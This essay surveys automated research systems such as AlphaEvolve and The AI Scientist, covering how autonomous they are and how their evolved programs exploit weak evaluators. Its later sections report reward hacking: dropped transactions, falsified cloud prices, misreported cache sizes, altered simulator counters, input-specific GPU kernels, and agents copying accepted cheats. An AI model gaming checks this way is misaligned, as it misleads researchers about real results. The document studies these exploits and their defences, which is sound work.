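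Calling these systems open-ended is easier to justify if the term means only that the search keeps many lines of development available. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents, and a greedy loop would have discarded both. But the Hyperagents paper defines open-endedness as continual invention without a fixed objective or a predefined end, and its experiments use fixed benchmarks and a set number of steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge there that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The 2025 paper suggests evolving the tasks along with the agents, which would remove the single fixed objective. It would also make progress harder to measure, because earlier and later agents would no longer be scored on the same test.

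## Autonomy: which decisions the system makes and which people make

The time a system runs unsupervised is a poor measure of its autonomy, because it mostly depends on how long the evaluator takes and how large the budget is. Karpathy's agent can edit a training script all night, and an AlphaEvolve search on Google's cloud can last a week. The AI Scientist often finishes a paper within a day, but it makes more of the decisions, including the choice of research question.

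A better measure of autonomy is the share of the kinds of decisions in a project that the system makes without a person. Counting individual decisions would make almost any loop look fully autonomous, because one run may contain thousands of choices between candidates and only one choice of problem.

The system makes a decision if the outcome could have been different without anyone changing its instructions. Karpathy wrote autoresearch's rule for keeping edits, but he couldn't know which edits would lower the loss, so the system chooses which edits to keep. If a person limits a search to 100 proposals and it stops there, the person decided when to stop.

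Ten kinds of decision cover most projects. The last column describes The AI Scientist's template-free mode and its three workshop papers.

| Decision | autoresearch | AlphaEvolve | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Person | Person | Shared: a person names the field |
| Formulate it | Person | Person, sometimes from an AI draft | System |
| Write the evaluator | Person | Person, sometimes from an AI draft | System |
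| Supply hints and a starting program | Person | Person, sometimes from an AI draft | System |
| Propose edits | System | System | System |
| Choose what to keep | System | System | System |
| Stop | Person | Person | Person, through preset limits |
| Select what to report | Person | Person | Shared: people picked the papers |
| Interpret the result | Person | Person, with AI summaries | System |
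| Verify it | Person | Person, sometimes with AI provers | Shared: people checked the code |

Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve each make two of the ten decisions alone. The AI Scientist makes six alone and shares three with people. These counts are only a rough guide to autonomy because some decisions matter more than others. A badly chosen evaluator can spoil every later step, while stopping at the wrong time usually just wastes money.

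*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the assistant that produces the AI drafts in the AlphaEvolve column. A user explains the problem in ordinary language, and the assistant writes the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. Sometimes the user's description or the assistant's draft was wrong at first, so users test the draft on a small scale and correct it before starting a long search.

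A system may also be allowed to make a decision but never make it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, gave agents ten research codebases and let them rewrite the training algorithm in each. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like running time, settings or model size without changing how the model learns. The other 122, which did change how the model learns, averaged 0.226 against 0.126, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. These bolder changes may not have caused the higher scores, since agents that reasoned for longer were also much more likely to attempt them.

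### Published scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed numbered levels, much like those for self-driving cars. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses six:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analyzing data or optimizing a given function | Define the task, interpret the result |
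| 2 | Several linked tasks | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
| 3 | A closed loop of experiments on a set question | Set the goal, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4 | A research programme in a broad field, including its own sub-questions | Set high-level goals, resources and review points |
| 5 | Everything, including the choice of important problems | Nothing within the discovery process |

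AlphaEvolve fits two of these levels. It optimizes a given function, which is King's example of level 1, and it runs a closed loop on a set question, which is level 3. The AI Scientist is at level 4 based on how it generates questions and writes papers, but at level 2 based on how people selected its output for the workshop. These systems are much more autonomous in some decisions than in others, so any single level assigned to them depends on which decisions are left out.

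*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey unrelated to Karpathy's similarly named program, gives most weight to verification. Its five levels run from human-only research (L0) to research that AI can complete without people (L4). The survey puts The AI Scientist at L2, where AI does the work and people verify it, because researchers still have to judge whether its results are valid, new and reproducible. A longer pipeline doesn't raise a system's level, which guards against mistaking a finished paper for finished research. But the scale also puts The AI Scientist on the same level as Aider, a coding tool that edits files under a programmer's guidance.

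The top levels also differ. At King's level 5, people have no part in the discovery process. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes a highest level at which a person still brings the idea, reviews progress, verifies the results and decides what deserves publication. Two teams could therefore both report "the highest level of autonomy" while giving people very different roles.

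*Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), a review in The Innovation Reviews, presents a workflow–autonomy framework that links the stages of research to levels of autonomy. This is closer to the table of ten decisions, because it allows for a system that is strong at one stage and absent at another. Guo and colleagues expect AI to take over large-scale exploration, execution and optimization, while people stay central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability.

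*ZGCM-1* (2026) presents an open model for mathematics and web search, and reports how independently AI worked on each task in the model's development. The main contributors rated each task from level 1 to level 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm were at level 2. A single average would have hidden this difference. The ratings are the developers' own impressions.

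These levels don't measure the value of a result. King notes that a level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces only trivial ones. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates results from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, separately for AI's contribution and for mathematical novelty. Aletheia autonomously solved four open questions posed by Paul Erdős, and the paper rates three of the solutions as having negligible novelty.

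### From an unattended run to a discovery

People often infer that a system made a discovery because nobody touched it while it ran. Written out, the argument is:

1. Nobody intervened during the run.
2. Therefore the system produced the result without human help.
3. Whatever produces a new and correct result without help has discovered it.
4. Therefore the system discovered it.

The claim that nobody intervened may be true of the winning run but misleading about the project. The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, about 200 each. They often started with a short run, watched what went wrong, changed the setup and started again. They committed to a search of several days only once the setup seemed sound. Because of these earlier changes, nobody had to intervene in the last run.

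The weak step is the one from 1 to 2, because a system that got no help during the run may still have had help before or after it. Feng and colleagues describe a paper on "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as generated by AI "without any human intervention". This is accurate for the mathematics. Aletheia found a method from a field unfamiliar to the people who had raised the question. But the question came from those people's own research, they gave it to Aletheia after a model had done well on a special case, and a human author wrote the final paper.

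A defender of the argument can reply that this standard is unfair, because Andrew Wiles gets the credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem even though Fermat posed the problem and other mathematicians supplied many of the tools. I think the reply is right, and it suggests that step 2 should instead say that the system produced the result without help on the hard part. One way to test this is to change what people contributed, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system still gets the result.

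A search that runs for days may depend on an evaluator that an expert spent weeks designing. One participant in the AlphaEvolve study wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in higher dimensions) as possible. The obvious score was the number of hyperplanes, but the search soon got stuck because a set that almost worked scored no better than one that was far from working. The participant asked about partial credit for near misses, and the AlphaEvolve team suggested combining it with a high penalty for missed edges. If a search succeeds only after a change like that, the people who redesigned the score did some of the hard work behind the construction the system found.

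In the second case, a pipeline chooses its own question and people then pick its best paper. As with The AI Scientist's workshop papers, the system still did the work in the chosen paper, but the selection hides how often it succeeds. If 5 per cent of a pipeline's papers are good, the chance of at least one good paper among 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, so a team with expert readers will nearly always have something to show. A user without such readers would get about two or three good papers among the 50 and have trouble identifying them.

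### What a hint is worth

Gideoni and colleagues used the 26-circle task to test the effect of changing the human contribution. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for this task gives the model the best known sum of radii, 2.635. It also includes advice to use circles of different sizes, with larger ones near the centre, to place circles carefully at corners and edges, and to use standard optimization software to find the best radii once the centres are in place.

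That last tip reveals much of the method. With the centres fixed, the rule against overlap becomes rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the known distance between centres i and j. All the conditions are then linear, so standard software can find the best radii exactly. The search only has to find the 52 coordinates of the centres, instead of all 78 coordinates and radii.

With the expert prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result of 2.63598 in three runs out of three. With a prompt that contained minimal knowledge of the problem, it did so in one run out of three. The starting program and all other settings were the same. With only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompts were equally good, the expert prompt would still get three of the four successes one time in five. The one success with the minimal prompt shows that the system can reach the result without the tips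 in the expert prompt. The tips probably made success more likely, but a chart of scores against proposals would not have shown their effect.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the hint contained no method. The problem was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible in a finite plane of q² points. For every point x of the plane, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through x, except perhaps x itself. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to construct such a set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points of the plane.

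Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment, telling it that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible. It immediately found sets that leave out a constant multiple of q^(3/2) points, and later matched the stated size. For q = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the sets found without the hint leave out about 94,000 points, and those found with it leave out about a million. Perhaps the formula helped the model recall the published construction. Either way, only someone who knew the answer could have given this hint, so the second run is weak evidence of how AlphaEvolve would do on a problem where nobody knows the target.

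In three dimensions, people did more of the work. AlphaEvolve produced a promising Nikodym construction from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyze. The researchers simplified it by hand and added ideas from probability, which led them to a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known.

The choice of score mattered too. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score that varies continuously with the distances between the cylinders, instead of the natural score, the number of touching cylinders. This made the search faster and more successful. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better for users who were experts in the problem. This is based on their experience, not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the Nikodym experiment.

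Other evidence suggests greater autonomy. People usually needed a few hours at most to prepare a problem for AlphaEvolve. For Kakeya sets in four dimensions, AlphaEvolve came close to the best published construction, and may have slightly improved on it, without access to the paper that contains it. In three dimensions, an AI system called Deep Think proved that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions works, and another, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean accepts. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

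The few hours of preparation also depended on the months that Google's in-house experts had spent learning how to set up problems for AlphaEvolve. For kissing numbers, for example, they learned to evolve time-limited search programs instead of asking for the points directly. The developers put such lessons into the assistant's instructions. A newcomer who types a short description now benefits from these lessons, but a record of the newcomer's own work would not include them.

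### Choosing the experiments

Choosing what to try next is one of the two decisions that all three systems in the table make alone. It is hard to judge from an ordinary run how well a model chooses, because a good idea can fail through bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the quality of the ideas from the quality of the code. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second model, called the Coder and always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, which the Researcher never sees.

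The eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting training text or predicting human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and at most 120 hours in total. The Researcher receives scores on validation data but not on the test data that determine its final result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits but designed experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

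The main measure is the compute multiplier:

```
multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score
             / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score
```

If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. A model that far outscores the expert therefore gets credit only for how early it passed the expert's final score.

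Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed a bit less than half the expert's computing time. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results differ enormously from task to task, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

Since December 2025, the best models have improved mainly by reaching good results more quickly. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months.

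AI systems still interpret results less carefully than the best people. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores vary between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The AI and human submissions were closer in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in those or in the human submissions.

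In TasteVal, the Researcher proposes experiments, interprets the results and chooses which one to submit. People choose the problem, the data, the budget and the scoring function, and spent about 30 hours on each task. In a smaller experiment on four tasks, the Researcher did not receive the scoring function or the validation data and had to judge its own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts whose results set the standard had been able to see their scores. Still, a drop of about half would be expected if the system's results depend largely on a good evaluator.

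The benchmark doesn't cover choosing what to study. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer by giving six models seven recent papers on language processing and asking for small follow-up experiments, ranked by how worthwhile they are. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three language models judged them. They rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, and judged that 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

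The models were not as good at choosing among their own ideas. A model's top choice was the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the first experiment the model had listed. If this holds more widely, a person who selects from a model's ideas adds judgment that the model can't yet reliably supply. In an assessment that Kanke cites, METR saw no sign that four leading AI companies were letting agents decide their research agendas or budgets.

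### What a report has to disclose

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists must disclose accurately what such agents contributed, and must answer for the work themselves because the agents can't bear moral responsibility. King wants every scientific claim to carry a machine-readable record that separates human from machine contributions. For the systems here, a reader can fill in the table of ten decisions only if the report includes:

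- where the problem came from, and whether the prompt revealed a known answer or target;
- the full prompt, the starting program and the evaluator, including any instructions built into the tool;
- every change that people made to these, and the result that led them to make it;
- all the runs, including abandoned ones, and who stopped them;
- how many outputs people chose from, and whether they had seen the results when they chose;
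- who interpreted and checked the winning result, and how.

The prompt is probably the easiest item to publish and among the most useful. Gideoni and colleagues could measure the value of ShinkaEvolve's hints only because its default prompt was public. AlphaEvolve is closed, so they could say only that it had probably used more domain knowledge than their own runs.

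## What evaluators check, and how programs score without doing the task

A published evaluator helps readers only if they can tell what passing it proves. Nearly every evaluator would accept some programs that don't do what its author wanted, and a program that scores well this way is an exploit. An edit that rewrites the tests is an exploit, and so is one that skips half the work by accident.

### Six kinds of evaluator

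| Kind | Example | A pass certifies | It doesn't certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Lean, on AlphaProof's proof about an AlphaEvolve construction | The formal statement follows from the axioms | That the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended |
| Exact check of a construction | The 26-circle task | The circles fit, and the sum of radii is right | That no better packing exists |
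| Simulator | Cloudcast, a task about copying data between cloud regions | The plan is cheap in the simulation | That the real network would charge the same |
| Timing test | KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks | The kernel gave right answers on the test inputs and beat a chosen baseline | That it is right on other inputs, or that the baseline was fast |
| Measured accuracy on data | val_bpb in autoresearch | The model predicts this text this well | That it predicts other text equally well |
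| Model judge | The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer | A model approves of the paper | That the experiments took place as described |

The kinds near the top give firmer guarantees, but only about the property they test. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) introduces Anvil, a small programming language for model-written code. Anvil has no pointers, recursion or unlimited loops, so every well-formed program is certain to finish and can't corrupt memory. That guarantee is close to a proof, but it also covers a program that always deletes the most useful item from a cache.

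Many evaluators combine several kinds of checks. For example, a timing test first compares the program's output with known answers, and a simulator may first check that a plan is valid. A program can score well without doing the task if even one of these checks has a gap.

### A scheduler that skips 297 of 300 transactions

One task in ADRS-Bench, a collection of problems from computer systems, is to put database transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. A candidate receives three workloads of 100 transactions and returns a schedule for each. The makespan is the time that the schedules take, and the evaluator computes

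```
score = 10^6 / (1 + makespan)
```

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods on this task, 40 times each, with 200 proposals per run. Two of them were OpenEvolve and EvoX. The third, AdaEvolve, adapts its search as it goes. These were the best programs:

| Method | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
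| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction from each workload and ignores the other 99. It passes because the validity check is too weak:

```
check in use:   no transaction appears twice in the schedule
check needed:   each of the 100 transactions appears exactly once
```

A list with a single entry can't contain a repeat. Its makespan of 46 gives a score of 10⁶/47 = 21,277, while the best program that completes the whole task scores 10⁶/228 = 4,386. By the formula alone, an empty schedule would score 1,000,000.

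OpenEvolve's winning program completes two workloads and drops about 45 transactions from the third, which puts its score 13 per cent above that of the best complete schedule. It is in some ways more worrying than the program that scored nearly five times the previous best, because a 13 per cent gain looks like ordinary progress and is less likely to make someone read the code.

Once a run contains such a program, selection favors it over genuine ones. A greedy harness makes the exploit the parent of every later proposal. A harness that picks from the top ten programs still picks others at first. But any child that keeps the shortcut also scores 21,277, whatever else the model changed, so near-copies soon fill all ten places. A child that restores the missing transactions drops to 4,386 at best, and the harness ranks it as a failure. Better scheduling can't raise the score much either, because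 a list of one transaction has no order to improve. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level.

The population methods only partly protect against exploits. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores, so extra copies give a program no advantage, but the selection rule still strongly favors the highest-scoring group. Islands contain an exploit only until programs move between them. A MAP-Elites grid protects a complete scheduler from an exploit only if the chosen features happen to put the two in different cells.

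Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. Three runs drawn at random from the 40 would have had about a 15 per cent chance of including at least one that used it. More runs therefore make a comparison more reliable but make an exploit more likely to produce the best score. The exploit also raised AdaEvolve's average over the 40 runs to 4,766, the highest of the three methods. If both exploiting runs scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below the averages of EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229).

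In their first paper, Oved and colleagues left these programs in the results so that scores stayed comparable with earlier work. For their second paper, they reran the winning programs and scored each run by its best program that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's result fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times. Three runs dropped out of the results because their best programs were all exploits.

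### Why searches find wrong programs that pass

Program search had this problem long before language models wrote the edits. GenProg, a 2009 program-repair system, later became known for fixing 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs.

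For 37 of the 55 supposed repairs, no reported patch produced the right output on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code, so a program could pass by quitting immediately. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on every test, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some of the deletions created security holes.

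Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only disable code, to see how little passing the tests meant. Kali found patches that gave the right test outputs for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Kali can't write a repair in any normal sense, so GenProg's passing patches were hardly evidence that GenProg could.

When the researchers corrected the test scripts, added cases that exposed the earlier bad patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. One likely reason is that the kinds of edit it could make rarely included a correct repair.

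In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the correct patches and the wrong patches that passed every test for two later repair systems. A system could typically produce at most one correct patch per bug, and wrong patches that passed were usually orders of magnitude more common. If 1,000 wrong patches pass for every correct one, a search that stops at the first passing patch will nearly always return a wrong one. Language models improve these odds because they tend to propose sensible edits. But if a wrong program can outscore all the correct ones, finding it once is enough for a search that keeps the highest scorer to return a wrong program.

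### Simulators that use the candidate's own figures

A simulator can also give a wrong score by accepting information from a candidate that it should have determined independently. In Cloudcast, a candidate plans how to copy data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. It returns the plan along with data on the network links, and the simulator computes the bill from that data instead of from the network in the task. If a plan sends 100 gigabytes over a link that costs 9 cents a gigabyte, the true bill is $9, but if the candidate's data lists the price as 1 cent, the simulator records $1.

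Oved and colleagues found false prices in 2 of the 113 winning Cloudcast programs that they could rerun. One of the two was the best program from EvoX, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over independent sampling from 8 to 5 per cent. Both programs delivered all the data, so they would have passed a check for complete delivery, and rerunning them gave the same false prices. The researchers found the error only by comparing the links in the plan with the real network.

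They audited five tasks in all, with 120 runs on each:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Winning programs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with transactions missing | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans with false prices | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | Programs that answered 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
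| Circle packing | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn (spreading points in a triangle) | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |

The researchers kept the PRISM failures out of the published results by filtering on the number of requests each program answered, which the logs recorded. The evaluators for the last two tasks check the finished construction directly, so a program has much less to misreport.

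Dwivedula and colleagues found a similar gap while evolving rules for a cache, a small, fast memory that has to delete old items to make room for new ones. They first let Claude Opus 4.5 write the whole rule, including its bookkeeping. After 50 iterations, several programs, including the best one, reported 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item but used up to 40. The simulator used the reported size to decide whether another item would fit, so these programs held more than the cache had room for and found the requested item more often.

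This helps more when the items are small. If each takes 64 bytes, the simulator counts 80 bytes where the program uses 104, so the cache holds 30 per cent more items than it should. With items of several thousand bytes, the gain would be under one per cent. The exploit had inflated the improvement, but after the researchers corrected the sizes by hand, the best rule still beat the simple policy of deleting the oldest item by 1.2 to 13.7 per cent, depending on the workload.

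Dwivedula and colleagues also gave the job to a coding agent ten times. In four attempts, the agent's code changed counters in the simulator that it was only supposed to read. Another program could free the same memory twice, a serious bug that never showed up in testing.

### GPU kernels and the right comparison

Speed is hard to measure fairly, and some of the best-known false results involve kernels. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to turn operations from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into faster kernels. The company's headline claim was a speed-up of 10 to 100 times. It also reported translating more than 90 per cent of operations successfully, and said about 75 per cent of the results were faster than PyTorch's own.

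Outside researchers could not reproduce the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article that carries the company's correction of 24 February, the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels skip the correctness check in a number of cases.

In a later paper from the same company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmark itself. Their new search produced kernels that ran on average 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch across 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times as fast on the tasks without known loopholes. Some exploits had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

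Sakana had published an archive of about 30,000 of the old kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to screen that archive before comparing its own system with it. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and checked the next fastest.

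In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated two reasons why kernel results can be too high. They tested seven models available in May 2026 on KernelBench's 250 problems, taking five independent samples per model for each problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average speed-up of 1.43 under the original rules. After two corrections, its average fell to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

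One correction was to KernelBench's PyTorch baseline. Recent NVIDIA chips have special units for multiplying matrices, and PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers if the user changes one setting, which slightly reduces precision. KernelBench had left that setting off, so a model could score well just by writing a kernel that used those units. With the setting on, PyTorch itself ran more than 1.5 times as fast on 24 per cent of the problems.

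The other correction added hidden inputs. KernelBench drew its test inputs from numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried each kernel on those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any kernel that gave a wrong answer.

| GPT-5.5's average speed-up | Original rules | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
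| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (faster baseline) | 0.85 |
| All problems | 1.43 | | 0.88 |

Most of the drop on chains of operations therefore came from the slow baseline rather than from cheating. Hidden inputs mattered much more on single operations. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on chains of operations when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special units by default. Its kernels were 1.63 times as fast as the baseline.

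The most extreme exploit was a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because all the test numbers were positive, the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged if it had the dimensions used in the test, for a measured speed-up of 374 times, and computed ReLU properly for any other dimensions. Changing the signs of the test numbers exposed the exploit, which testing different sizes would have missed.

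Zhang and colleagues report geometric means, which reduce the effect of such a kernel. If 99 kernels match the baseline and one has a measured speed-up of 374 times, the geometric mean is 1.06 and the ordinary average is 4.7.

Some shortcuts are legitimate, and you can't always tell which from the code alone. A kernel written for one fixed input size can run faster because the programmer can plan its loops and memory in advance. CUDA programmers do this routinely, since they often know the sizes their network will use. They don't normally know that every input will be positive. If they did, they could skip ReLU, and GPT-5.5's shortcut would be a sensible optimization. A reasonable test is whether the shortcut relies on something that will also be true when people use the program, not just in the evaluator.

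### Exploits that other agents copy

An exploit can spread through copying as well as selection. Harnesses often show the model high-scoring programs as examples, and the model may copy an exploit from them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of copying in 17 experiments on teams of coding agents. The agents shared a record of earlier submissions that resembles the archive in an evolutionary search, although they were not running one.

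Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code around the tests and to report any impossible task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. With this model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

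Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission and that the record gives them a working method. After a rejection, agents no longer have the permission but can still see the method.

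This suggests that a search harness should delete a detected exploit from all later prompts instead of showing it with a bad score, though Vaid did not test deletion. Starting fresh sessions may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

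The effect also depends heavily on the model. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted, it reported the faulty test. All these experiments explicitly forbade the shortcut, but a search prompt that asks only for a higher score may not tell the model that skipping transactions is wrong.

### What the automatic defences catch

No single automatic check stops all the exploits described so far:

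| Defence | Skipped transactions | False Cloudcast prices | ReLU shortcut | Altered cache counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that the candidate can't change | No | Only if it also covers the price list | No | Yes |
| Hidden inputs | No | No | Yes, if some are negative | No |
| Coverage check | Yes | No | No | No |
| Running the program again | Only with a new check | Only with a new check | Only with new inputs | Only in a clean copy |

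The first step is to lock the evaluator, which Google's cloud version of AlphaEvolve does by leaving it with the customer. Locking the files is not enough, because the transaction exploit worked without changing the evaluator's code. A candidate program may also run in the same process as the evaluator, with access to its memory or counters.

Tight restrictions on what the model controls can reduce performance. Dwivedula and colleagues limited the model to choosing which of eight cached items to delete. The resulting rules no longer interfered with the simulator, but the best one barely beat a standard policy that deletes the least recently used item. It improved on deleting the oldest item by at most 7.76 per cent, compared with 7.53 per cent for the standard policy.

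The final design, Vulcan, gives the model much richer statistics about the cache while trusted code does the bookkeeping. On some workloads, its rules cut the share of failed lookups by up to half compared with existing policies. However, each new kind of task requires building its own trusted code.

Hidden inputs catch programs tuned to the visible ones. They didn't help with the transaction task, where the evaluator drew a random workload each time, because dropping transactions raises the score on any workload. They also can't fix a badly chosen problem. In three KernelBench problems, which Zhang and colleagues removed, the right answer is zero for every input, so a kernel that just wrote zeros would pass every test.

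If the harness reveals which hidden inputs a kernel failed on, the model can fit later proposals to those inputs as well. The researchers therefore warn against revealing such results to systems that revise their work. Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made KernelBench, has since strengthened its tests. *KernelBench v0.1* supports a wider range of random inputs and changes problem sizes that had made some kernels trivial.

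Coverage checks are the simplest defence. For the transaction task, a single comparison would confirm that all 100 transactions are present. The hard part is thinking of that comparison before the search finds a program that exploits its absence. A useful habit is to describe a program that does almost nothing, such as one that returns an empty list, and confirm that it scores badly.

Rerunning winning programs is useful mainly because it lets someone apply a check that the original evaluator lacked. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and reran a program only when it would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six reruns per run instead of 200. They point out that storing one coverage number per candidate during the search would have made the reruns unnecessary.

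A check inside the loop prevents the search from wasting its budget on refining an exploit, whereas an audit after the search can only remove the false record.

### Having a model read the code

A reader who understands the task can notice a shortcut that nobody wrote a check for. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a harness in which coding agents write the candidate programs. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads its code for such shortcuts, and the harness bars suspected exploits from becoming parents of later candidates.

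They tested it on the 26-circle task with 40 million tokens per run. When no second agent checked the code, the raw scores of the stronger model, gpt-5.2-codex, exceeded 10¹⁰. Such scores are geometrically impossible because the areas of the circles can't add up to more than 1, so the sum of the 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Oved and colleagues had found no exploits among their 120 winners on this task. The difference is probably because Vesper's agents had free access to a folder that included the evaluation code, so they could change even an exact check.

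For the runs without a second agent, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 afterwards. Each row below covers two runs with the second agent and two without:

| Model | Agents can look up earlier attempts | Best valid score without second agent | With second agent | Candidates per run, without and with | Flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 452, 338 | 7.8% |
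| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 742, 568 | 16.6% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 110, 101 | 0% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 90, 87 | 0% |

The second agent used tokens that could have generated more candidates, and the search with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer. Detection did not raise the best valid score in any row. With the stronger model, the score with detection was at best equal, to five decimal places, to the score without it, although Ishibashi and colleagues say that detection improved the result. Discarding impossible scores worked just as well here and used no extra tokens.

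That method requires a known limit on the score, which is easy to find for circles but often impossible to find for the speed of a program. It would also miss an exploit that inflates the score only slightly, such as to a false 2.7. A second agent is therefore more useful on tasks where no limit is known.

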